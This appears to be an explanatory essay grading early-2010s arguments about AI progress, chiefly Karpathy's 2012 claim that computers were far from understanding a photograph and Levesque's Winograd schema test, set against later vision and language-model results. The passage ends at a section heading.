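# Early-2010s arguments about AI progress, graded against what happened

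## AI in 2010 to 2012, and how to grade an old argument

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising objects, translating text or making plans. People have made forecasts about AI since the field began. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, and he expected machines to succeed about 30% of the time by 2000.

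Between about 2010 and 2012, researchers, futurists and sceptics argued in print about human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a typical person. They disagreed about when it would arrive, what it would take to build, and whether it would then improve itself. Events up to December 2026 settle much of that disagreement, but a fair grade for each argument also depends on the evidence available when it was written.

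### What AI systems could do around 2010

The successful systems of the period each did one thing. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by 2010 a chess program on a home computer could beat almost anyone, but it could only play chess. Researchers who wanted more called their goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could handle a wide range of tasks, including new ones.

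In computer vision, researchers still did much of the work by hand. To get a computer to recognise a dog in a photograph, they first wrote a procedure that turned the picture into a list of measurements, or features, such as the directions in which the brightness changes around many points of the image. A learning algorithm then searched for a boundary between the lists from pictures of dogs and the lists from other pictures. The algorithm learned only this boundary, so training could not recover anything important that the features left out.

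From 2010 researchers could compare such systems on a large common benchmark, a fixed set of test items. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the benchmark's yearly contest, in which programs had to name the object in a photograph from among 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per picture and scored an error only if all five were wrong. The 2010 and 2011 winners both relied on hand-designed features and had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. A trained person gets about 5% wrong, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

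Machine translation had gone further in letting the computer learn. In Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011), Franz Och, who led Google's translation team, said that people used to write dictionaries and grammar rules for translation systems, but language proved too complex for the rules. Och's team instead searched the web for texts that people had already translated, and its systems stored statistical associations between the two languages. Och said that a system could translate faster and more accurately if it could hold more associations.

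Google's first translation service, in 2001, used commercial software to translate eight languages to and from English, as Google's *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012) recounts. By 2012 the statistical system covered 64 languages and had more than 200 million users a month, according to Softpedia's *One million books' worth of text each and every day*. But Och conceded in DW's *Online translation* (2012) that a French web page was less pleasant to read in machine translation than in a human version.

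### Neural networks before their return

A neural network is a program built from many simple units, joined by adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the program processes an example, compares its output with the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this, often millions of times. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. The networks learn their own features, so nobody has to decide in advance what to measure in a picture of a dog.

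Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scaling means improving models mainly by increasing their size, data and training compute. Google's translation team was already doing something similar with older statistical methods. In *Doubling Up*, Och (2008) expected translations to keep improving as the team mined more data. In 2010 it was far less obvious that the same approach would work for neural networks, and across most of AI.

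One reason is that few people were trying. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three leading neural-network researchers, later wrote that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks, the kind best suited to images, until the ImageNet contest of 2012. Their colleague Jürgen Schmidhuber quotes the remark and disputes much of their history in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. He points to a neural network that set a record in recognising handwritten digits in 2010, and credits faster hardware more than new algorithms. So there was already evidence that neural networks could work well, though on a much easier task than recognising objects in photographs.

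Machine learning as a whole was small too. NeurIPS, one of its main conferences, had 1,354 attendees in 2010 and 1,676 in 2012, compared with about 26,000 registrants in 2025 (NeurIPS, 2025). Many of the early attendees worked on methods other than neural networks.

Opinion then changed quickly. In 2011 a machine-learning blog said that neural networks seemed to be making a comeback, but warned that it might be "too early to call". A later post on the same blog, *Deep Learning 2012*, called the 2012 gains in speech and image recognition "a significant capability breakout". Those gains included a neural network's victory in the ImageNet contest. Deep learning reached the front page of the New York Times on 23 November 2012 (IPAM, *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning*, 2012). An author writing in early 2011 therefore had much less evidence than one writing at the end of 2012, so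 a grader needs to know when an argument was written.

### Who was arguing about the long run

Many of the people who argued about human-level AI were not closely involved in this work. The best known was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, who reasoned from the exponential growth of computing power and predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small non-profit centred on the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, focused on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build better AI still. The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky over whether advanced AI would come from a few insights or from hardware and accumulated knowledge. The physicist David Deutsch argued that nobody could build it without a new understanding of how knowledge works. Philosophers at Oxford's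 Future of Humanity Institute and a few working AI researchers also took part in the debate.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 predictions about AI that the Singularity Institute had collected, some from as far back as the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with abilities comparable to a human's. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. The paper also reported that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced that result to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala both accept the correction, which does not affect the finding that experts' dates varied widely.

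Forecasts differ partly because people forecast in two ways. Some take the inside view, forecasting from the details of the case at hand, while others take the outside view, forecasting from how similar cases turned out. In machine translation, Och recalled that sixty years earlier people had promised to solve the problem within five years, so someone taking the outside view would discount any new promise. Someone taking the inside view would instead consider how much translated text the web now holds and what a statistical system can do with it.

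The outside view depends heavily on which cases count as similar, though it sounds the more modest of the two. Kurzweil grouped AI with computer chips and hard drives, which had improved exponentially for decades. A sceptic could use the same method to group it with the early promises about machine translation and reach the opposite conclusion.

### The grading method

Armstrong and Sotala also proposed tools for judging predictions. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, then tried them on five well-known cases, among them the first conference on AI, at Dartmouth College, and Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement. The method for the eight cases that follow is close to theirs and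 has four steps:

1. Record the exact claim and its date, with the author's own definitions.
2. Fix what would count as true.
3. Find the outcome and its date.
4. Judge the reasons separately from the claim.

The second step leaves the most room for cheating. Armstrong and Sotala use the example of the philosopher John Lucas, who argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a formal system cannot recognise the truth of a certain statement about itself. They reduce this to a claim an observer could check, that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI and programmers will have to deal with it. The new claim is more useful and more likely to be true, but much weaker than what Lucas wrote. Graders can cheat by weakening an argument they like until it cannot fail, or by exaggerating one they dislike until it cannot succeed. They should therefore grade the claim the author made, and grade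 any weaker version separately.

In the fourth step, the grader writes out the argument's assumptions, including those the author left unstated. A number of forecasters expected AI to arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its operations per second. That follows only if AI needs no new ideas, and Armstrong and Sotala complain that forecasters often didn't show this. They also suggest asking whether the argument would still have worked if history had gone slightly differently. The grader gives less credit to an argument that needed a run of luck to succeed.

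An invented example shows why the two verdicts have to stay separate. Suppose that in 2011 Ana predicts that telephones will take accurate dictation by 2020, because linguists will by then have written down all the rules of English. Tom predicts that they will not, because accurate dictation takes far more recorded speech and computing power than anyone has. By 2020 telephones take dictation well, because companies collected enormous amounts of recorded speech and bought the computers to learn from it. The linguists never finished their rules. Ana was right for the wrong reason, while Tom understood what the task required and misjudged only how soon somebody would supply it, so he would have been the better person to ask in 2020 about the next task.

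### Where grading goes wrong

Vague wording is the most common problem. Armstrong and Sotala mention a forecast of an "Omega point" in 2040, which nobody can check without first working out what an Omega point is. Even "within thirty years" may mean a best guess or an outer limit. To graph the forecasts, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of each range, and when a forecaster gave no date for human-level AI, he used their date for partial or superintelligent AI instead. That is reasonable for a graph of 95 points, but it discards much of what each person said. A grader with only a few cases can keep the ranges and mark a case "unclear" when its wording allows two readings.

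Some forecasts, such as Kurzweil's for 2029, have deadlines that have not passed as of December 2026. His forecast can already be true if a machine has met its terms, but it cannot yet be false. Claims that AI will never do something have no deadline, so they can be proved false at any time but never confirmed. In such cases a grader can report only how things stand so far.

Forecasts stated as probabilities are also hard to grade, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance has not made a mistake if it happens, since one in ten such events should happen. A single outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. If Ana had given telephone dictation an 80% chance and Tom 40%, its arrival would favour Ana by two to one, the ratio of their probabilities, which is weak evidence. Measuring calibration, the match between stated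 probabilities and how often the events occur, requires many forecasts from the same person, and hardly anyone in these debates left enough.

Hindsight is harder to guard against because graders don't notice its effect on them. The 2010 record on handwritten digits looks like an obvious sign to a reader who knows that deep learning succeeded, and the people who ignored it look careless. But the blogger who thought it was too early to call in 2011 followed the field closely. The remedy is to ask what a well-informed person could have known when the author wrote, and to judge the author's reasons against that.

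A set of verdicts can be misleading because of how the examples were selected, even when each verdict is correct. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) used Yudkowsky's early forecasts to argue that people should not give his estimates of the risk from AI special weight. Two of the forecasts were clearly wrong. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology (atomic-scale machinery) by 2010, with human extinction as the likely result. Garfinkel understands that this fear was a large part of why the Singularity Institute was founded. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected the institute's own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Most of the other examples, including Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson, were arguments that Garfinkel thought overconfident but that events had not settled.

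Garfinkel himself called the examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a full survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. Readers still objected that the review listed only negative examples, and that anyone could draw up a similar list against any prominent thinker. One added that people who work on new questions will have mixed records, since only people who never make a bold claim have no failures to list. In later reflections, Garfinkel admitted that he should have explained how he chose the examples. He had read old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that Yudkowsky was habitually overconfident, and taken the cases that came to mind first. He still thought the nanotechnology forecast was informative, because very few people that age found an organisation on such a belief and spend years working on it.

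The two misses still count as misses, but the objection makes them weaker evidence of a general tendency. Calculating an error rate also requires counting the successes, which Garfinkel had not done.

The same complaint applies, in a milder form, to the eight cases here. Each is an argument, or a group of arguments, that somebody published or defended with reasons in the period, and that later events have some bearing on. They are not a random sample, because these conditions favour people who wrote at length and whose work others kept reading, and leave out the many forecasts that came without reasons. A tally of right and wrong verdicts would therefore be weak evidence of how well the forecasters of 2010 to 2012 did as a group. The cases are better evidence of why particular arguments succeeded or failed.

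## Karpathy in 2012: computers are far from understanding a photograph

On 22 October 2012 Andrej Karpathy, a doctoral student in computer vision at Stanford, wrote a blog post titled *The state of Computer Vision and AI: we are really, really far away*. It is about a photograph that he found both funny and depressing. On his website's index page, he offers the post to "those who like to think that AI is anywhere close".

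Karpathy was a sceptic with first-hand experience of the kind of method that later succeeded. His adviser was Fei-Fei Li, one of the organisers of the ImageNet contest, and in 2011 he interned at Google Brain, then a very small group, where he worked on large-scale learning from unlabelled videos. His argument is easier to check than most from the period because he listed what a computer would have to work out to understand one particular picture.

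### What a person sees in the picture

*Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) reprints the photograph's caption, which dates it to 9 August 2010. Marvin Nicholson, who organised President Obama's trips, is weighing himself in a locker room at the University of Texas. Obama stands behind him and presses a toe on the scale while other men look on and laugh.

Karpathy listed things a viewer understands from the photograph in about half a second. The viewer sees a group of people and three mirrors, and realises that some of the "people" are reflections. They recognise Obama from the few pixels of his face, helped by the suits around him. The scale is only a few white pixels against a pale background, but the man's pose suggests that he is weighing himself. The viewer also sees that Obama's foot is on the scale, which requires working out the three-dimensional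 layout of the room from a flat picture.

The viewer needs some physics too. A scale measures the force on it, so Obama's foot will make the reading too high.

The rest of the list is about what people know and think. Nicholson is facing the other way and probably can't feel such a slight push, so he doesn't know what Obama is doing. People are self-conscious about their weight, so the number will confuse him in a few seconds. The men in the background expect this and find it funny, so the viewer is thinking about what they think about Nicholson's thoughts. The scene is funnier because presidents don't usually do this.

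Karpathy wrote that the pixels were "just a tip of a huge iceberg" and that the hardest task in AI was to work out the rest from prior knowledge. Vision systems in 2012 could choose a label for a picture, draw boxes around objects or estimate a person's pose. He called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with this task.

He also disagreed with people who argued that a clever learning algorithm and much more data would be enough, because he thought the field was missing "many crucial pieces of the puzzle". He expected getting the right training data, in the right form, to be as big a problem as making the inferences, and asked how anyone could even begin to collect data on how a scale works. Finally, he thought computers might need embodiment, meaning a body with which to act in the world and learn from the results. He gave no dates for any of these claims.

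### The ImageNet result of the same month

The ImageNet organisers had released the full results of their 2012 contest on 13 October, nine days before the post, according to ImageNet's challenge page (2012). Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a neural network that had an error rate of 15.3%, or 16.4% when trained only on the pictures the organisers supplied. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2%, according to ImageNet's results table. The Tokyo team had combined four kinds of hand-designed feature but did no better than the 2011 winner, so the older approach seemed to have stalled.

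The Toronto network took the raw red, green and blue values of the pixels as input. Its first five layers were convolutional, which means that each one slid many small grids of numbers, called filters, across the picture. At each position, the network multiplied the filter's numbers by the values underneath and added up the results. A high total meant that the patch matched the filter's pattern. Filters in the first layer typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complicated patterns. After some of the layers, the network kept only the strongest response in each small area, so a pattern's exact position mattered less. Three more layers combined the responses from the whole picture and gave each of the 1,000 categories a probability.

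The network learned its filters from the training pictures, with none designed by hand. It had 60 million parameters, and the team trained it for about a week on two graphics processors. To speed up training, they used units whose output keeps rising as the input rises, because units that level off learn slowly. They also used dropout, which switches off units at random during training, to make it harder for the network to memorise the pictures.

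Karpathy mentions ImageNet in the post only as an example of a narrow task and says nothing about the new result. That result did not refute him, since naming the main object in a photograph covers very little of his list. But it was relevant to his claim about data and training, because the Toronto team had used roughly the recipe he was making fun of: a lot of data, a standard learning algorithm and a few new tricks.

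Networks improved quickly on the benchmark after that. By September 2014 the best one had an error rate of 6.7%, close to a trained person's 5%, and Karpathy wrote a post about competing against it.

### From captions to jokes

Next came systems that wrote whole sentences. In 2014 several research groups, including Karpathy and Li's, built systems that captioned photographs. A convolutional network turned the photograph into a list of numbers. A recurrent network, which handles a sequence one item at a time, then used those numbers to write the caption, choosing each word based on the ones before it. Both networks learned from photographs that people had captioned. Karpathy and Li also matched phrases in the captions to regions of the picture, so their system could describe parts of a scene separately. Work of this kind made up much of Karpathy's doctorate.

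A good caption for the Obama photograph might have been "a group of men in suits standing in a room". That covers the first item on Karpathy's list but leaves out the physics and the joke. The captioning systems had learned only from pictures and short descriptions, which rarely explain how a scale works.

Language models, which learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, supplied much of the missing knowledge. In 2022 DeepMind connected one to a vision network in a system called Flamingo. Azerbayev (2023) uses Karpathy's photograph to explain why anyone would want such a system in *Flamingo*, a set of slides for a Yale course. DeepMind froze the vision network and the 70-billion-parameter language model so that further training would not change them, then trained new layers between them that let the language model use information from the picture as it wrote. The training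 data included 1.8 billion captioned images, 27 million short captioned videos, and a large collection of web pages that mixed pictures and text.

In March 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4, a language model that could also take pictures as input. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes several visual jokes that GPT-4 explained. One shows a bulky, old-fashioned monitor connector plugged into a smartphone, and GPT-4 wrote that the humour came from the absurdity of the combination. Another, which 1cademy describes, is a comic about a model that has memorised its training data. A statistician recommends several sophisticated remedies, while a neural-network researcher just says to add more layers. GPT-4 explained the contrast and added that the caption made it funnier because adding layers often works.

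OpenAI chose these examples, so they show that GPT-4 could explain a visual joke but not how often it succeeded. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022), a benchmark of New Yorker cartoons later used to test GPT-4, gives a better idea of how often. Three judges compared GPT-4's explanation of a cartoon with one written by a person. All three preferred GPT-4's in only 8 of 130 cases. Unanimity is a strict standard, but people were clearly still better at explaining the cartoons. GPT-4 worked from written descriptions of the cartoons, so the gap was not due to poor vision.

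### Why the photograph is now a poor test

Leading models can now explain a photograph of a practical joke, including what the victim doesn't know. But asking a current model about this particular photograph no longer proves much, because its training data very probably includes both the test and a full set of answers. Karpathy's list has been on the web since 2012. Azerbayev's slides reproduce the start of it, and Eversberg reprints the photograph with Karpathy's question.

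Karpathy mistakenly wrote that the men are in a hallway, but the photograph's caption places them in a locker room. A model could give either answer by repeating his description or the caption, without using the picture.

A better test would change the scene. Friends could re-enact the joke for a new photograph, but with the joker's foot hovering just above the scale. A model that examines the picture carefully should answer that the reading won't change, while one that relies on memory will explain the old joke. Models do make this kind of mistake. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), 8% of wrong answers were cases where a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that had changed.

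Researchers can also use less familiar jokes. *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology* (2026) collects humorous videos and separates what happens in each from what it implies. In one, an artist about to draw a portrait looks at the sitter and turns the paper sideways. A description of the artist's movements would miss the joke, which is that the sitter is too wide for the paper.

### What machines still get wrong

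*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Swiss university EPFL, compared seven general models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with programs built for a single visual task. The comparison used standard tasks such as finding objects, tracing their outlines and estimating how far away each part of a scene is.

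Most of these models answer in words, while the tasks require outlines or maps of distances, so the researchers broke each task into small questions. To locate an object, for example, they divided the picture into a grid, asked which cells contained part of the object, and repeated this on a smaller area. They also put the specialist programs through the same restrictions, to check how much of any difference in performance came from this awkward procedure. The general models were worse than the specialists at every task. They did better at identifying things than at judging distances and the angles of surfaces.

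Developers have since replaced all seven models, so the EPFL results are weak evidence about late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* is more useful. Kelly and colleagues at Google wanted questions that people find easy and models sometimes get wrong. They wrote questions that each tested one skill, such as counting objects or reading text in an image, and kept those that at least one of five early-2026 models failed. They also wrote variants of each question, changing names, layout or the order of clauses. Four people tried each original question without AI, web search or a calculator, and the researchers dropped it if fewer than three succeeded.

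After further checks they had 136 groups of four questions (544 in all), 58% of which included a picture. They published only 112 of these so that developers could not train models on the rest. Eighteen models then answered every question six times.

The researchers report the average success rate on a single try and a much stricter score, which is the chance that a model gets all four versions of a question right four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. If a model answers one version correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. Six correct answers give 15/15, or 1. Five give 5/15, so one wrong answer reduces the score for that version to a third. Multiplying the results for the four versions gives the score for the group.

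| Model | Single try, all questions | Sixteen in a row, all groups | Sixteen in a row, mathematics and symbols | Sixteen in a row, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

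On a single try, the best models did at least as well as people. The human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest. But the models lack reliability, especially with pictures.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, but most of the questions had pictures, so comparing scores on questions with and without pictures is better evidence. On the stricter score, the nine best models got 83% to 97% on groups of text-only questions and 64% to 89% on groups with pictures. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its stricter score from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision.

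The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). These shares are approximate because another AI model classified the errors, though a second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases. Many answers were nearly right, such as a count that was off by one. Objects partly hidden behind others, such as keys bunched on a ring, also led to errors.

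Models do worse on other tests. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 items on 21 visual abilities. Eight models all failed 16% of the items in each of three runs, and they all failed 61.8% of the counting items. The researchers later added GPT-6 Astra, which came first in 11 of the abilities, but the best score of any model for reading text in pictures was still 45.3%. GPT-6 Astra got 96.8% on a single try in *Humanity's First Exam*. The scores depend heavily on how researchers chose the questions, so neither benchmark shows how often a model misreads an ordinary photograph.

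*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) comes closest to Karpathy's list, since its pictures test what people can do with objects, what causes what, and what people are thinking. The researchers sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models. In 53%, the model got something visible in the picture wrong, such as size or the direction somebody was facing. In another 41%, it missed something the picture only implied, and in 5% its logic was faulty.

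This is partly the reverse of what Karpathy expected. He thought the general knowledge behind a picture would be hardest for computers, whereas models now often have that knowledge and misread the pixels. But 41% is a large share, and in pictures about other people's thoughts the most common problem was a missed cue. A model may have learned that people are self-conscious about their weight and still fail to detect which way Nicholson is looking.

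### How the claims turned out

Karpathy was right about the state of the field in 2012, when no system could do more than a small part of what he described. "Very, very far" is harder to grade as a forecast. GPT-4's explanations of jokes came about ten and a half years later, which is a short time for a problem he could not see how to start on, even if it is a long time to a doctoral student. He gave no date, so the verdict on the forecast is "unclear".

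It also depends on what counts as understanding a picture. In a textbook chapter on vision, Gabriel Kreiman describes a visual Turing test, which a machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's, whatever the picture or question. Current models would probably fail, because they make different mistakes than people do. Kelly and colleagues found that people did best on the vision questions, where models did worst, and that models tended to do well on the kinds of question people found hard.

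**More data and ordinary training will not be enough.** This was mostly wrong. Karpathy joked about people who thought that a better objective and a few adjustments to the training algorithm would make everything "just pop out". Developers later trained models on a simple objective, predicting the next word, with much more data and computing power, and many abilities did emerge. In his defense, some pieces were missing in 2012, above all the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. But the transformer is a general design for learning from sequences, with no built-in knowledge of mirrors, scales or embarrassment.

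His reasoning was weak at the same point. He listed many kinds of knowledge and concluded that the field was missing many pieces, but one training method can teach many kinds. In October 2012 there was little evidence that one method would do so. The Toronto network had learned to name objects, but nobody had shown that a similar approach could teach a computer physics or psychology. His doubt was reasonable for the time, though he stated it too confidently.

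**The right data will be hard to get.** This claim did better. Karpathy wrote that the form of the data would matter, and it did. When DeepMind trained a smaller version of Flamingo without the web pages that mixed pictures and text, its overall score on image and video benchmarks fell from 70.7 to 53.4. When DeepMind left out the captioned images instead, the score fell to 60.9.

He missed that much of the data already existed. People had written at length about how scales work, why they dislike being weighed and what makes a prank funny, so nobody had to collect a separate dataset for each inference. His point may also help to explain the failures that remain. People who write about a photograph rarely record exactly how many keys are on a ring or which of two chairs is nearer the camera, so models learn these things badly from text and captions. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmarks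 don't test it.

**Computers may need bodies.** Karpathy called this "a seemingly inescapable conclusion". He hedged with "may", but in the same sentence wrote that "the only way" to build computers that interpret scenes as people do was to give them years of continuous experience and the ability to interact with the world. The stronger statement was wrong, at least for the kind of understanding on his list. GPT-4 had no body, yet it could explain how physical objects and people's expectations combined to make a picture funny.

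The mistake was to assume that a computer would have to learn about the world as a child does. A child finds out about scales by standing on them, but once many people have done this and written about it, a computer can learn a good deal from what they wrote. The writers had bodies, so the knowledge still came from physical experience. But that supports only a much weaker claim than Karpathy's, which was about what the computer itself would need.

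The better defence is that today's models fail at exactly the things a body might teach. They misjudge positions and directions, and lose track of objects that are partly hidden. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, 62% of the failures on questions about how people could use an object came from misjudging its size or whether it would fit. People practise these judgments constantly as they reach for things and walk around them.

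Even so, these failures don't show that a body is necessary. They could also come from captions that leave out positions, or from the way a model compresses a picture before processing it. They are also becoming less common. On the strict vision score in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra got 73.9% and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra got 90.2%, while Claude Fable rose from 30.5% in version 5.1 to 62.4% in version 5.2. Gains this large between versions of a chat model suggest that developers have not reached a limit that only a body could remove. Karpathy's claim was about interpreting scenes, so it doesn't cover physical skills such as robot grasping.

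Karpathy later moved away from the comparison with living things. In Dwarkesh's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that animals may not be a good model for AI, because evolution produced them by a very different process. He gave the example of a zebra, which can walk as soon as it is born and so can't have learned to walk from experience (summarised in ishankhire's *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy*, 2026).

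The claim that a body would help a computer see remains open. Researchers could test it by training two models on the same text and pictures, also training one of them on a robot's experience, and comparing how often each gets positions or counts wrong.

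## The Winograd schema test of 2011: language needs common-sense reasoning

Karpathy doubted that computers could easily acquire the everyday knowledge a person uses to understand a photograph. The year before, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had proposed a test of such knowledge in which a computer would read short sentences and work out what a pronoun in each one referred to.

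Levesque meant this test to replace the Turing test, which he disliked because it rewards deception. The programs that won contests based on the Turing test relied largely on jokes and canned small talk to fill five minutes of conversation. A question about a pronoun has one right answer, so a program can't avoid it by changing the subject, and marking needs no expert judge. Levesque named the test after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contains the original example. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) expanded the proposal.

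### The trophy and the suitcase

The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Readers know at once that "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so it can't show which one is meant. A reader seems to need to know that an object fits only inside something larger, and then to work out which item's size is the problem.

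The two sentences make up a Winograd schema. The examiner picks one at random and asks what is too big, or too small. Any rule that ignores the changed word has a 50% chance of being right, because it gives the same answer to both sentences and that answer is correct for only one of them. For example, a program that always chooses the first thing mentioned will be right about "big" and wrong about "small".

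A program might still find a clue in the changed word. Levesque and colleagues therefore rejected sentences such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant. They also replaced a racecar with a delivery truck in a sentence about a vehicle zooming past a school bus, because writers often use "racecar" and "fast" together.

They hoped that the remaining schemas were "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large collection of text would reliably find the answers. In one schema, "she" had either "given" or "received" help. The two words appear in very similar contexts, but swapping them changes who "she" refers to.

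### What passing was supposed to require

Levesque and colleagues thought the test was far beyond the programs of 2012. Someone could accept this claim about difficulty without any view on how a program would eventually pass.

"The Winograd Schema Challenge" argued that a program would need common-sense knowledge about space, time, emotions and social life, and a way to reason with it, to pass the test. The argument started from how people understand Winograd's example, in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. According to the paper, we can tell that "they" means the councillors only because we know why a council might refuse a permit.

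"The Winograd Schema Challenge" favoured the knowledge-based approach, in which people write facts in a formal language and a program draws conclusions from them, as the Cyc project had been trying to do since the 1980s. The paper called this "the most likely path to success", but if statistics over large collections of text worked better, "so be it". It added that a system using statistics alone, without knowledge or anything like reasoning, would not be in the spirit of the test. Whether a successful statistical program had passed fairly could therefore depend on whether one thought it had picked up some knowledge.

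Finally, "The Winograd Schema Challenge" claimed that anything that passed the test would very probably be doing something we would call thinking in a person. The philosopher John Searle had long argued that a machine could produce the right answers without understanding anything, like somebody who follows a rulebook for replying in Chinese without knowing the language. Levesque replied that a system with no understanding would be too big to fit in the universe. A table of replies to every string of twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000, for example, would need 10,000²⁰ or 10⁸⁰ entries, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. This argument works well against a rulebook for a whole language, but much less well against one for a test with a few hundred questions and two possible answers to each.

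Other researchers saw the weakness early. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) quotes an email that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter sent to Davis in February 2011. Hofstadter expected engineers to find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one kind of sentence without getting any closer to understanding language. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built one of the first systems to do much better than chance.

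### Chomsky, Norvig and Marcus

Many people shared the suspicion of statistics. In May 2011, at a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked the linguist Noam Chomsky about the growing use of probabilities learned from large amounts of data. According to the transcript in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*, Chomsky said that researchers in this field counted a model as successful if it approximated "unanalyzed data". He compared this to filming swarms of bees and calculating what they usually do next. The predictions might be better than a bee scientist's, but bee scientists wouldn't care, because they aren't trying to predict swarms.

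Chomsky's most concrete evidence came from how children find words in a stream of speech. In the 1950s he assumed that statistics would be enough. The next sound is fairly predictable in the middle of a word and much less so at the end, so a drop in predictability should mark a boundary. Charles Yang, a former MIT student, later showed that in English this method finds syllables instead of words. It does much better with the added rule that each word has one main stress. Chomsky said he knew of no real success for statistical methods that didn't also rely on some built-in property of language.

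Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had spent about fourteen years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before he switched to probabilities. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, he agreed that engineering success is not the only aim of science, but he considered such success evidence that a model had got something right.

Norvig's best argument was that Chomsky had refuted only one simple kind of statistical model, the Markov chain, which predicts each word from the last few. If a sentence begins "She never, ever, ever, ever" and the repetition continues long enough, "She" is no longer among those last few words, so the model can't choose between "fiddle" and "fiddles". Norvig accepted this, but pointed out that newer statistical models represented the structure of whole sentences.

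Norvig also tested a claim from Chomsky's 1957 book *Syntactic Structures*. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense but grammatical, and reversing the word order makes it ungrammatical. Chomsky had argued that no English speaker had ever encountered either version, so a model based on past frequencies couldn't tell them apart. Norvig trained a crude model on books from 1800 to 1954, giving word sequences that weren't in them a small probability instead of zero. The model assigned the grammatical version a probability about 10,000 times higher.

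In November 2012, days after deep learning reached the front page of the New York Times, Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wrote a New Yorker article that was more specific about what was missing. *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?*, excerpted by pbokelly (2012), called deep learning "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". Marcus wrote that it had no way to represent causes, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms, and no obvious way to make logical inferences. He thought it would probably struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling", and that it was a long way from using knowledge of what objects are for. He noted that even IBM's Watson used such techniques as one part among many.

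Chomsky's complaint was about explanation, so a program that got every schema right would not have answered it. Marcus doubted what programs could do, and Winograd schemas could test several of those doubts. For example, a program that can't represent causes should fail to work out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big."

### From guessing to 90%

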